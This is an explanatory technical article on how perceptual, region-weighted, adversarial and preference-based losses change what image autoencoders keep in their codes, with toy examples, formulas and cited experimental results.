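# Training encoders to keep the features people notice: perceptual losses, region weighting and preference fine-tuning

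## Why would an encoder need to be pushed toward what people notice?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. Its encoder turns the input, here an image, into a short list of numbers called the code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. Engineers use encoders to compress pictures, to give image generators something smaller than raw pixels to work with, and to give other programs a compact description of a scene. Several lines of research try to make the code keep the details that people notice. Some change how training measures error, and others fine-tune the encoder on people's judgments. All of them respond to a property of ordinary training that simple arithmetic can show.

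Training runs as follows. The encoder $f$ maps an image $x$ to the code $f(x)$, the decoder $g$ maps the code to a copy $g(f(x))$, and a reconstruction loss $d$ measures how far the copy lies from the original:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,d\big(g(f(x)),\,x\big)\,\big]$$

The usual choice for $d$ is the squared difference between the two images, added up over all pixels. An optimisation algorithm adjusts both networks step by step to lower the average. The code usually holds far fewer numbers than the image, so some information has to be discarded, and the loss determines which. The formula doesn't take an observer into account, so an error of a given size in a patch of sky counts as much as the same error in somebody's eye.

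### A face is a small part of a picture

People do not spread their attention evenly. In *Faces and text attract gaze independent of the task*, Cerf, Frady and Koch tracked viewers' eye movements over natural scenes. Viewers who were free to look anywhere looked at faces 16.6 times more, and at text 11.1 times more, than at similar regions, after a correction for size and position. In *Faces in scenes attract rapid saccades*, Borovska and de Haas (2023) found that eye movements toward faces in cluttered scenes reached a higher peak speed than movements toward inanimate objects. The pause before them was also shorter, but only for small movements early in a trial that continued the path of the previous movement.

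A human-salient feature is a property of the input that people notice and that changes their judgment, however few pixels it occupies. Gaze is only indirect evidence of salience in this sense, since people can look at something without minding slight errors in it. But it seems safe to guess that they do mind slight errors in faces and text.

A face 32 pixels wide and 32 high covers one in 256 of the pixels in a 512 by 512 image, or 0.39%. If the decoder gets every pixel of the face wrong by 51 grey levels out of 255, a fifth of the whole range, the total squared error is the same as if it got every pixel of the image wrong by about 3 grey levels (51 divided by the square root of 256). Squared error therefore penalizes a ruined face and a faint tint that most viewers would probably miss equally.

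### Two features and a code of one number

As a toy example, suppose images differ only in a background feature $b$ and a face feature $f$, which vary independently and both average to zero. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 9 for the background and 1 for the face. The code is a single number, a weighted sum of $b$ and $f$, and the decoder is also linear.

If the code is $b$, the decoder returns the background exactly. It has no information about the face, so its best guess is the average face, and the expected squared error is 1. If the code is $f$, the error is 9. Mixtures do not help. For a code that points at an angle $\theta$ away from the pure background, the error is

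$$10 - (9\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = 1 + 8\sin^2\theta,$$

so any admixture of the face makes things worse, and an even mix costs 5. Training ends with a code that preserves 90% of the variance and a decoder that gives every image the same face.

If we now multiply the squared errors in the face feature by a weight $w$, a code that keeps the background has a weighted error of $w$, while a code that keeps the face still has an error of 9. The best code therefore switches to the face once $w$ exceeds 9. Weighting the face errors by $w$ has the same effect as stretching the face feature until its variance is $w$, and the best one-number code keeps whichever feature has the larger variance. The switch is abrupt, from a code that contains only the background at $w = 8.9$ to one that contains only the face at $w = 9.1$, and it raises the plain squared error from 1 to 9.

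The ratio could be much larger than nine. If the face and the rest of a 512 by 512 image each varied as one block, with the same variance per pixel, the ratio of their variances would equal the ratio of their areas, and $w$ would have to exceed 255.

The example is a special case of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most and ranks them by variance. Plaut (2018) recalls in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* that the leading principal components give the least total squared error of any linear code of the same length. A linear autoencoder trained on squared error learns the same subspace, though its individual code numbers need not match individual components. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) restate in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible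 to PCA* that, for a code of one number, the best weights point along the direction of largest variance, whatever the distribution of the data.

Real encoders are nonlinear, and the same work shows that they can learn features a linear encoder misses. Conde Mendes and colleagues build artificial data with two hidden factors. The first visibly affects the variance. The second doesn't show up in the covariance and is uncorrelated with the first, but still depends on it statistically (its average might shift with the square of the first factor, for instance). A linear autoencoder misses the second factor. A nonlinear one with a single hidden unit can pick up both, even though its reconstruction error on new data is higher. So a nonlinear encoder can learn a feature that it would not learn from variance alone, provided the feature depends statistically on a larger one. In the two-feature example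 the features are independent, so an encoder can't learn the smaller one this way. Conde Mendes and colleagues argue that with independent factors, even their benchmark algorithm fails to find the second one when the number of samples grows only in proportion to the dimension of the data.

### The subspace test on photographs

Dropping the low-variance directions of real images would be harmless if they held only noise. The main evidence that they hold more comes from Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They computed the principal components of an image dataset and projected every training and test image onto either a top subspace (the directions of largest variance) or a bottom one. They then trained a classifier, a small network called ResNet9, on the projected images.

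On TinyImageNet, a dataset of labeled 64 by 64 photographs, the top subspace with 90% of the pixel variance gave 45% test accuracy, while the bottom subspace with 20% of the variance gave 55%. (The shares exceed 100% because the subspaces overlap.) The peer-reviewed version, *How Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024), reports the same figures. Wherever the images had backgrounds, the bottom subspace gave higher accuracy at every level of filtering.

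The experiment shows that information useful for recognising objects lies in components that contribute little to squared error. It does not show that a short code could hold that information. The subspaces were compared by share of variance, and in natural images variance falls roughly exponentially from one component to the next, so the bottom 20% of variance is spread over many more directions than the top 90%. An encoder that kept only the bottom subspace would therefore need a very long code.

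Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025) show in *From Pixels to Components* that the top principal components of an image carry its colours and the bottom ones its edges. They applied this finding to a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. The standard method hides square patches, but they hid a random set of principal components instead. They then trained a probe, a small predictor, on the frozen code to test what could be predicted from it. On TinyImageNet a linear probe reached 22.5% accuracy, against 15.5% for patch hiding at its best setting. On CIFAR10, a simpler dataset with ten classes, the figures were 59.0% and 50.7%. Changing what the network had to predict was enough to change what the code contained, even though the training target was still a squared error. This is a modest confirmation, because the networks were tiny and the accuracies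 are low.

The exception for images without backgrounds fits the toy example, because when a picture contains only the object, the object is the main source of variance and plain squared error needs no correction. Balestriero and LeCun measured how much of the label structure the $k$ leading components capture, on a scale from 0 to 1, for seven datasets. For images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification agreed closely even when the code was only 20% as long as the input. The agreement was weaker on CIFAR100 than on CIFAR10, which has the same kind of images but coarser classes. On TinyImageNet, the measure rose only linearly with code length and reached full agreement only when the code was as long as the image.

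### Large features come first

A longer code might seem to dissolve the problem. Give the two-feature example a code of two numbers and both features fit, with no error at all. But training takes time, and the features do not arrive together. Let $s$ be the fraction of a feature that the copy reproduces. In the simplest linear case, with one code number per feature and equally small starting weights in encoder and decoder, gradient descent gives

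$$\frac{ds}{dt} \propto \lambda\, s\,(1-s),$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the feature. The face, with a ninth of the variance, takes nine times as long to reach any given level.

Deep networks learn in the same order. Balestriero and LeCun trained deep autoencoders, some convolutional and some fully connected, and projected their reconstructions at successive stages of training onto the principal components of the original data. The networks learned the top subspace first and the bottom one at an exponentially slower rate, which they attribute to the steep fall of variance in natural images. An earlier paper, *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022), found that the error of a small sigmoidal network falls in steps separated by plateaus, with each drop corresponding to one more principal component.

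This would explain why reconstructions look good long before the code becomes useful, and why the accuracy of masked autoencoders on ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, was still rising after 1,600 passes through the data. An engineer who stops training when the loss curve flattens may therefore stop before the encoder has learned the small features. Balestriero and LeCun also found that two autoencoders with equal reconstruction error can differ greatly in how useful their codes are to a classifier.

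### How far the evidence reaches

Training on pixels can still produce a good encoder. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in the linear case, hiding patches of the input can reduce the mismatch, depending on the dataset and patch size, while adding Gaussian noise has no effect on it. The strongest evidence for pixel training comes from *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained a masked autoencoder called Pixio on 2 billion web images, with larger hidden blocks and a deeper decoder. The comparison was with DINOv3, a leading Meta encoder trained by comparing codes of different views of an image, without reconstructing pixels. With both encoders frozen, Pixio estimated indoor depth with an error of 0.268, against 0.320 for DINOv3. Pixio also did better at 3D reconstruction and matched or beat DINOv3 at segmentation, which labels every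 pixel by what it belongs to. It did slightly worse at zero-shot depth estimation in driving scenes.

In the original masked autoencoder with a 32-block encoder, the most useful features appear as early as block 20. Yang and colleagues conjecture that a weak decoder forces the encoder's last blocks to do part of the decoder's job and store pixel detail. If so, some of the problems that seem to come from squared error are caused by how the work is divided between the two networks.

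But Pixio's depth scores average over pixels, so large surfaces dominate them much as they dominate squared error, and a face covering 0.39% of the image would hardly change them. The usual segmentation score averages over classes instead, so a class that covers little area counts as much as one that covers a lot. But it depends only on whether each pixel gets the right label, such as "person", and a code can support that label without keeping the details of the face. The training set was also filtered to reduce text-heavy images, and text is one of the things people look at most.

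Theory suggests how to reconcile the two sets of results. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) solved linear versions of both kinds of training: reconstruction, and joint embedding, which makes the codes of two altered copies of an image agree. Reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant part of the input is weak, because it depends less on a careful choice of alterations, and joint embedding is preferable when the irrelevant part is strong. If the alterations are badly matched to the irrelevant part, more data does not fix the problem for either method. The wall behind a person is relevant to estimating depth but mostly irrelevant to judging the person's face, so for that judgment the background's variance of 9 is the kind of strong irrelevant part that causes trouble for reconstruction. Masking does not remove every problem of this kind.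 *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) reports that a significant share of the variance in masked-image encoders' codes reflects where a patch sits in the image, whatever the patch shows.

A larger gap is that Balestriero and LeCun tested whether a network can name the object and did not ask people which of two reconstructions looks better. A reconstruction can do well on either measure and badly on the other. A portrait with misaligned eyes is still easy to classify as a person, and a shift in colour that leaves every edge in place may spoil a picture for a viewer without making it harder to classify. Their result establishes that squared error ranks features in a different order from the one that a particular human-defined task requires. Given the arithmetic of small faces, squared error's ranking likely differs from human preference too, but that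 needs separate evidence.

A remedy can act in four places, and the toy example has room for each:

- The measure of error. A perceptual loss compares image and copy in the features of another neural network, where the face may vary more than the background does. An adversarial loss adds a penalty from a second network that learns to tell copies from real images.
- The location of error. Region weighting keeps the pixel measure and multiplies it where the face or the text is, as $w$ does.
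- The code itself. An extra training term can pull the code toward that of a pretrained encoder, with no change to how the loss compares pixels.
- Human labels. People judge which of two images is more like a third, or which of two outputs they prefer, and fine-tuning adjusts the encoder to fit their answers.

Of the three methods, only preference fine-tuning always involves asking people. The other two usually approximate what people notice with an engineer's guess or a network trained for some other purpose, although some perceptual losses also have weights fitted to human judgments.

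## What does a perceptual loss change in the code?

A perceptual loss measures the copy's error in another network's features, which are the numbers its layers compute. This loss network is usually an image classifier trained earlier for another purpose, and its weights stay fixed. Engineers mostly use perceptual losses to get sharper pictures, but the decoder alone could make the pictures sharper, so finding out whether the encoder keeps different things requires testing the code.

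### The LPIPS formula

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced a widely used version, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). At each layer $l$, the loss network outputs a list of numbers, one per channel, for every position $p$ in a grid over the image. LPIPS rescales each list to length one, which gives $\phi_{l,p}(x)$. It then subtracts the copy's list from the original's, multiplies each channel by a weight from the vector $a_l$, adds up the squares, averages over the layer's $N_l$ positions and sums over layers:

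$$d(x,\hat x)=\sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_p \big\|a_l\odot\big(\phi_{l,p}(x)-\phi_{l,p}(\hat x)\big)\big\|^2$$

With VGG, an older classifier that became the usual loss network, the sum runs over five layers and there are 1,472 channel weights.

Human judgments affect the loss only through those weights. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgments of 64-by-64-pixel image patches in a dataset called BAPPS. In the main task, a person saw a patch with two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original, which took about three seconds. Some distortions were standard, such as noise, blur and compression, and others came from 96 small autoencoders. To fit the weights, the researchers kept VGG frozen and computed its distance from the original to each version. A small extra network predicted the person's choice from the two distances, and training adjusted the channel weights to improve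 the predictions.

LPIPS is mostly a distance between a classifier's features, and fitting it to human judgments improved it only slightly. Averaged over six test sets, a person would agree with the other raters 73.9% of the time. Squared pixel error agreed with them 63.2% of the time, and VGG features that had never been fitted to any judgments agreed 67.0% of the time. On the outputs of real image-processing algorithms, fitting the weights added 1.5 points for VGG and 0.3 for AlexNet, a smaller classifier. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network on the judgments, agreement rose on the kinds of distortion used in training, but the network transferred less well to the real algorithms.

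### A squared error with many weights

For small errors, the formula reduces to something close to the toy example of a background feature and a face feature. Let $e=\hat x-x$ be the error in the copy, written as one long list of pixel differences. If $e$ is small, the features of layer $l$ change by about $J_l e$, where the Jacobian $J_l$ is a table of how much each feature changes per unit change in each pixel. Putting this into the formula gives

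$$d(x,x+e)\approx\sum_l (J_l e)^\top W_l\,(J_l e)=e^\top M e,\qquad M=\sum_l J_l^\top W_l J_l,$$

where $W_l$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the squared channel weights divided by $N_l$. Plain squared error is the case where $M$ is the identity matrix. Near a good copy, then, a perceptual loss is still a squared error, but the weight depends on the pattern of the error. Training sends the gradient $2Me$ back to the decoder, and through it to the encoder, where squared error would send $2e$.

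Suppose that errors in the background and in the face are two separate pixel patterns of equal size, and that $M$ gives them weights $m_b$ and $m_f$ with no interaction. The loss is then $m_b e_b^2+m_f e_f^2$. Dividing by $m_b$ leaves the weighted error of the toy example, with

$$w=\frac{m_f}{m_b}.$$

The one-number code switches to the face once this ratio exceeds 9, so the loss network's features have to respond more than three times as strongly to the face as to the background. This doesn't require anyone to mark where the face is. A network that hardly responds to a change in the background's brightness has a small $m_b$, which also raises the ratio and helps the face as much as a large $m_f$ would.

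In practice the same features often respond to both patterns, so $M$ has cross terms. Take $m_b=1$ and $m_f=9$, where background and face would tie without a cross term, and let the loss be $e_b^2+2e_be_f+9e_f^2$. The best code is now $b+3f$, in which both patterns contribute equal variance. Its loss is 6, compared with 9 for a code that holds either pattern alone. A perceptual loss can therefore produce a code that holds some of each pattern, and the abrupt switch in the toy example is a special case.

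$M$ depends on the image, so no single set of weights describes the whole dataset. The approximation also holds only for small errors, and a decoder that returns the average face for every input makes large ones. $M$ is therefore a better guide to which details survive late in training than to what the encoder learns first.

### Tests on the code itself

In an early test of this kind, Snell, Ridgeway and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Generate Images With Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used a hand-designed measure, structural similarity (SSIM), instead of a loss network. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small windows in two images, and its multiscale version repeats the comparison at several resolutions. Raters preferred the copy made by the model trained on SSIM to the one made by the model trained on squared error for 86.25% of 2,000 images. With variational autoencoders,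 whose encoders output a range of likely codes instead of a single one, the copy from the model trained on multiscale SSIM ranked first of three in 992 of 1,000 cases.

To test the code, Snell and colleagues trained autoencoders with only 32 code numbers on photographs of 38 people's faces under changing light, and then trained predictors on the codes. With multiscale SSIM as the training loss, the predictor misidentified 3.53% of the test faces, against 5.60% with either squared or absolute pixel error. The typical error in the height of the light source was about 6.0 degrees, against 7.2 for squared error. These differences are real but small. On a test set of about 480 images, the identity result amounts to roughly 17 mistakes against 27. After initial trials on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, showed only a modest benefit, the researchers chose a task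 in which they expected fine edges to matter. Because these are pictures of faces, the experiment doesn't test whether a small face survives in a large scene.

Pihlgren, Sandin and Liwicki (2020) addressed that question more directly in *Improving Image Autoencoder Embeddings with Perceptual Loss*. They trained the same autoencoders to minimize either squared pixel error or the error in features from an early AlexNet layer, with codes of 32 to 512 numbers. They trained predictors on the codes for three tasks: finding the lander in 64 by 64 frames of a moon-landing game, classifying the STL-10 photographs, and reading house-number digits in the SVHN dataset. The table gives the results for ordinary autoencoders at the best code length for each.

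| Task | Pixel loss, small network | Perceptual loss, small network | Pixel loss, linear predictor | Perceptual loss, linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander position (mean error in pixels) | 13.22 | 1.44 | 13.60 | 6.40 |
| STL-10 (accuracy) | 45.0% | 63.4% | 44.4% | 60.1% |
| SVHN (accuracy) | 81.9% | 84.0% | 29.3% | 70.6% |

The lander result is the most striking. With pixel loss, lengthening the code from 32 numbers to 256 reduced the small network's error by only 0.2 pixels, as one would expect if the encoder had hardly stored the lander. With perceptual loss, even 32 numbers gave an error of 2.11 pixels. This is the same switch as in the toy example, where the code went from storing the background to storing the face, but in a trained nonlinear encoder.

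The other two tasks are harder to interpret. AlexNet learned its features from ImageNet's labeled photographs, and the STL-10 images also come from ImageNet. Some of the 18-point gain may therefore come from class knowledge that reached the encoder through the loss, and a similar gain might not appear on unfamiliar images. On SVHN, the small network did almost equally well with either code, while the linear predictor did far better with the perceptual one. The pixel-trained code evidently held the digits in a form that a linear predictor couldn't use, so the perceptual loss mainly changed how the code stored them. For variational autoencoders, the perceptual loss lowered the small network's accuracy from 82.7% to 81.2%, although the paper generally favours perceptual loss for them too.

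To separate the encoder's effect from the decoder's, Pihlgren and colleagues retrained all the decoders on squared pixel error, so any remaining difference between the ordinary autoencoders had to come from their codes. On STL-10 and SVHN, the perceptually trained codes reached only 60% and 75% of the pixel-trained codes' reconstruction performance. They had lost pixel information that no decoder in the experiment could restore. On the moon-landing frames, the perceptually trained codes did slightly better than the pixel-trained ones, even by this measure. As in the toy example, a changed code is expected to lose some pixel accuracy.

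### Low pixel error with missing detail

A tokenizer is an encoder and decoder that turn images into the codes on which an image generator is trained. Tokenizers are much larger than the autoencoders of 2020 and have very low pixel errors, but they can still lose visible detail. In *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of autoencoder on ImageNet. The plain one, trained with only a pixel loss, had the lowest mean squared error, 0.0013, but its LPIPS distance was 0.172. In a picture of a cow, it merged the strands of the ropes on the animal's head. An autoencoder of the type used in Stable Diffusion, trained with perceptual and adversarial losses, had a slightly higher squared error of 0.0015 but an LPIPS distance of only 0.099.

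Lee and colleagues' own design combines a masked autoencoder with an LPIPS loss, and reached 0.0014 and 0.062. They added its training terms one at a time and tracked rFID, a distance between the feature statistics of reconstructed and original images. Hiding patches and regularising the code lowered rFID from 6.21 to 1.59 before any perceptual loss was added. Adding LPIPS then lowered it to 0.89 and slightly improved pixel accuracy. It also nearly halved the LPIPS distance, but that is hardly independent evidence, because the training loss now included LPIPS. The encoder and decoder were trained together, so these figures don't show which of the two improved.

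A separate comparison suggests that perceptual training alone does not guarantee a code that keeps the parts of an image apart. Lee and colleagues measured how well different codes separated labeled parts of face images, such as nose and ears. The Stable Diffusion type did worst, and the researchers concluded that its compression erases meaningful information along with fine detail. Their own encoder did much better. Both were trained with a perceptual loss, so the difference must come from elsewhere in the design, perhaps from the masking.

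### Which loss network?

The choice of loss network should matter if that network determines what the code keeps. In *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks*, Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues (2023) compared 56 loss networks, made by taking features from four depths in each of 14 ImageNet classifiers. One of their four benchmarks repeats the autoencoder test, with codes of 64 numbers and predictors for SVHN and STL-10. VGG-16 and VGG-19, in their original form without batch normalisation (a rescaling step inside the network), shared the best average rank. AlexNet averaged tenth of 14, so the 2020 results may understate how much a perceptual loss can improve a code.

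The depth of the layer mattered at least as much as the network's architecture. The best layer of the worst classifier did about as well as the worst layer of the best one. For most classifiers, late layers gave the best codes for STL-10 and middle layers the best for SVHN, while super-resolution, which adds detail to a low-resolution picture, worked best with the earliest layers. A classifier's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how well it worked as a loss network. For LPIPS-style distances, more accurate classifiers can even do worse. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites a 2022 study in which they matched the BAPPS judgments less well. Classifiers gain accuracy partly by ignoring differences that don't affect the label, some of which viewers may easily notice.

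Researchers have started to replace VGG with newer encoders, such as Meta's DINO models and SigLIP, which learns from images paired with text. *DINOv3-Guided Cross Fusion Framework for Semantic-aware CT generation from MRI and CBCT* (2025) compares synthetic and real medical scans using features from four layers of DINOv3, on the grounds that VGG is weak at pixel-level differences and biased toward its original task. *A Language-Informed Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) uses LPIPS, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 losses as baselines. When it combines them with a pixel loss, it gives LPIPS a weight of 0.1 and the other two 0.01, so researchers still have to choose the weights. Newer networks don't always work better. *Flow to the Mode* (2025), the paper on the FlowMo tokenizer, tried features from ResNet, a more accurate classifier than VGG, because they had worked well in an earlier tokenizer. FlowMo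 got better results with the VGG version of LPIPS.

The most systematic recent comparison is *FeaTok* (Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), which tests training the encoder without picture losses. A second decoder predicts a frozen encoder's features from the code. The usual picture losses, including LPIPS, train only the decoder that draws the image, because their gradients are blocked before they reach the code. The researchers trained the same image generator on each set of codes and measured gFID, which is computed like rFID but on generated images. With DINOv3 as the frozen encoder, gFID was 2.92 when picture losses shaped the code and 1.48 when feature prediction did. Feature prediction also gave better results with DINOv2 and SigLIP, while a mixture of both kinds of loss fell in between. Feature prediction did worse than picture losses with SigLIP 2, possibly because that encoder also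 learned to write captions. For all four encoders, averaging features from four depths worked better than using the first or last layer alone, which fits the earlier finding that depth matters.

This is good evidence that features make better targets than pixels for a generator. It is weaker evidence about whether the code keeps small details, since omitting them can make a code easier for a generator to learn.

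### Blind spots and small areas

The main objection to perceptual losses is that the encoder inherits the loss network's blind spots. If an error leaves the features of every layer unchanged, then $Me=0$, and storing the information that would prevent it doesn't lower the loss. One blind spot follows from the LPIPS formula. Because LPIPS rescales the list of channels at each position to length one, an error that multiplies them all by the same factor adds nothing to that layer's loss. Other blind spots depend on what the loss network learned. In the LPIPS study, the features of a network trained without labels tended to rate patterned noise as a smaller distortion than SSIM did. Pihlgren and colleagues (2023) suspect that late layers suited SVHN less because they had specialised in ImageNet's classes, and close-ups of house numbers look unlike most ImageNet photographs. Digits are a kind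 of text, so a classifier's late layers may be poorly suited to text in general.

Engineers usually respond to blind spots by keeping a pixel loss alongside the perceptual one. This adds a multiple of the identity matrix to $M$, so every error adds to the loss. But an error in a blind spot is then penalised only as much as it would be under squared error, which was the original problem. Engineers can also take features from a network that recognises faces or text, or from an adversarial discriminator, whose features keep changing during training. Either choice changes the blind spots but doesn't guarantee that none remain, and an attacker can search for any that do.

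The second difficulty is that LPIPS limits how much a small region can add to the loss. LPIPS averages over positions, so in the shallow layers a face that covers one in 256 of the pixels also covers about one in 256 of the positions. It also scales the channel vector at each position to length one, so every position has the same maximum contribution. Even if the decoder ruins the face, the face's positions can't account for more than about 0.39% of the layer's largest possible loss. Deep layers relax this limit, because each position there draws on a wide area around it. The human judgments in BAPPS don't correct the imbalance, because the raters judged small patches on their own and never chose between a flaw in the face and a flaw in the wall behind it, and because the fitted weights differ by channel but not by position.

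The lander is the best evidence against this, since an ordinary average over the image was enough to bring a small object into the code. For small errors, the outcome depends on the ratio $m_f/m_b$, and a loss network can make that ratio large without being given any regions. But the game's frames are mostly flat sky and ground, so little besides the lander produces strong features. In the earlier 512 by 512 photograph, the ratio would have to exceed 255. A loss network might reach that if it nearly ignored changes in overall brightness, but a crowd or patterned wallpaper behind the face would also produce strong features.

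## What does an adversarial loss add, and does it reach the encoder?

A perceptual loss depends on what its loss network learned from an earlier task. An adversarial loss uses a discriminator, a network that trains alongside the autoencoder, on the autoencoder's own mistakes. The discriminator receives real images and copies and scores each on how real it looks. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator so that its scores separate copies from real images and adjusting the autoencoder so that its copies score better. If the copies are smoother than photographs, the discriminator learns to give smooth images a low score, and the decoder then has to produce texture.

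### The VQGAN recipe

Many image tokenizers follow VQGAN, which Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) introduced in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. Its encoder outputs a grid of vectors, typically 16 by 16, and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. The decoder draws the image from those entries. The discriminator scores patches of the image separately. The autoencoder minimizes

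$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\mathcal L_{\text{code}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ is a perceptual reconstruction loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{code}}$ keeps the encoder's vectors close to the codebook entries, and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the copies score as real. Training recomputes the weight $\lambda$ as it goes:

$$\lambda=\frac{\|\nabla_{G_L}\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}\|}{\|\nabla_{G_L}\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\|+10^{-6}}$$

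Here $\nabla_{G_L}$ is the gradient with respect to the decoder's last layer. If the reconstruction gradient there is four times as large as the adversarial one, $\lambda$ is about 4, and the two weighted terms have gradients of about equal size at that layer.

Esser and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda$ to zero for at least the first pass through the data, and found that keeping it at zero for longer generally gave better reconstructions. Some later recipes use a fixed weight. *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025) trains a VQGAN for 600,000 steps with no adversarial loss and then sets the weight to 0.1.

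With 256 codes per image, VQGAN reached an rFID of 4.98 on ImageNet. The tokenizer of DALL-E, an early OpenAI image generator, used 1,024 codes and scored 32.01. That tokenizer was trained with neither a perceptual nor an adversarial loss, so the comparison doesn't show how much the discriminator contributed.

### The path of the gradient

In this recipe the adversarial gradient does reach the encoder. The score depends on the copy and the copy depends on the code $z$, so the picture losses send back

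$$J_g^\top\big(\nabla_{\hat x}\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda\,\nabla_{\hat x}\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\big),$$

where $J_g$ is the decoder's Jacobian. Picking the nearest codebook entry has no useful derivative, so VQGAN copies the gradient across that step unchanged. The balancing applies only to the decoder's last layer. By the time the two gradients arrive at the encoder, one may be much larger than the other.

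Engineers can also block the gradient by freezing the encoder before they train the decoder against a discriminator. *Conditional Perceptual Quality Preserving Image Compression* (2023) notes that researchers have disagreed about whether to let the gradient reach the encoder. Whether they should depends on whether the adversarial loss is lower when the code contains the face.

### A realistic face of the wrong person

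Suppose the one-number code in the toy example holds only the background. The best decoder for squared error then always outputs the average face, with an error of 1. A discriminator would soon learn to distinguish these outputs from real images, because real images don't all have the same face.

The decoder can instead draw a face $f'$ at random from the distribution of real faces. The expected squared error is then

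$$\mathbb E(f-f')^2=\operatorname{Var}f+\operatorname{Var}f'=2.$$

Because face and background are independent, the pair $(b,f')$ has the same distribution as the pair $(b,f)$. A discriminator that never receives the original can therefore only guess, and the adversarial loss is at its minimum even though the code contains nothing about the face. Switching to a code that holds only the face would not lower the adversarial loss, and the decoder would have to draw a random background, which gives an error of 18. The two codes had errors of 1 and 9 before, so the ratio between their errors is unchanged.

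A decoder can compromise between these two by outputting $s f'$, with $s$ between 0 and 1. Its squared error is then $1+s^2$. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the distributions of decoded and real faces, a standard measure of how far apart they are, is $(1-s)^2$. Raising $s$ from 0 to $\tfrac12$ increases the error from 1 to only 1.25 and reduces the squared distance from 1 to 0.25. So a small adversarial weight can remove much of the blur with little increase in squared error, without changing the code.

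The drawback is invented detail, such as eyes or lettering that look sharp and plausible but were not in the original. Face restoration, which repairs degraded portraits, gives a partial measure of this. *Latent Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow for Higher-Fidelity Perceptual Face Restoration* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared restored faces with the originals using a face-recognition network, where a larger angle means a less similar identity. GFP-GAN, an adversarially trained method, had an angle of 34.5 degrees, against 29.1 for the paper's own method. But GFP-GAN scored 75.3 on MUSIQ, an automatic quality measure that does not use the original, against 73.1 for the paper's method.

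### The perception-distortion trade-off

The toy decoder is a case of a general result by Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*. They consider an original image $X$, a degraded version $Y$ from which nobody could recover the original exactly, and a copy $\hat X$ made from $Y$, possibly with random choices. For an autoencoder, $Y$ is the code. They measure distortion with any dissimilarity $\Delta$ between original and copy, and realism with a divergence $d$ between the distributions of originals and copies. If $d$ is the total-variation distance, it has a direct meaning: an ideal observer who sees one image and has to say whether it is real will be right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 d$. The best realism available at distortion $D$ is

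$$P(D)=\min_{p_{\hat X|Y}} d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D.$$

By the theorem, $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, and it is convex if $d$ is convex in its second argument, as many standard divergences are. Convexity means that when either realism or accuracy is near its best, improving it slightly more requires a large loss in the other. The theorem holds for any distortion measure $\Delta$, so replacing squared error with a distance between VGG features doesn't remove the trade-off. In tests on 16 super-resolution methods, though, the trade-off tended to be milder for distortion measures that capture what an image shows.

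Blau and Michaeli also prove that a decoder can achieve perfect realism with at most twice the smallest possible squared error. It can always reach this bound by drawing at random from the originals that fit the code, in proportion to their probability. The random face is chosen this way, and its error is exactly twice that of the average face.

### If the encoder can change too

The theorem holds $Y$ fixed, so it describes decoders. In *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019), the same two researchers extended the trade-off to compression, where the encoder can also be chosen. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Perceptual Lossy Compression* that perfect realism exactly doubles the lowest squared error at a given bit rate, and that an encoder optimal for squared error remains optimal under that constraint. If the decoder draws from the originals that fit the code, its squared error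 is twice that of the averaging decoder for any encoder, and doubling every encoder's error doesn't change which one is best. Yan and colleagues conclude that the encoder doesn't need an adversarial loss. Their method trains an encoder on squared error, freezes it, and trains a new decoder against a discriminator. They tested it only on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits.

This conclusion depends on an assumption that Chen and Khisti (2026) bring out in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*. The doubling holds when encoder and decoder share no random numbers and whole sequences of copies have to look real. Consider a Gaussian feature of variance $\gamma$, stored with $r$ bits under perfect realism. Its error is

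$$2\gamma\,2^{-2r}\ \text{ without shared randomness},\qquad 2\gamma\big(1-\sqrt{1-2^{-2r}}\big)\ \text{ with an unlimited amount}.$$

Using a hundredth of a bit on the face lowers its error from 2 to 1.97 in the first case and to 1.77 in the second. The second curve is infinitely steep at $r=0$, so it is always worth storing at least a little about every feature. Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* that when the limits on both distortion and realism bind, even the features with the least variance get some bits.

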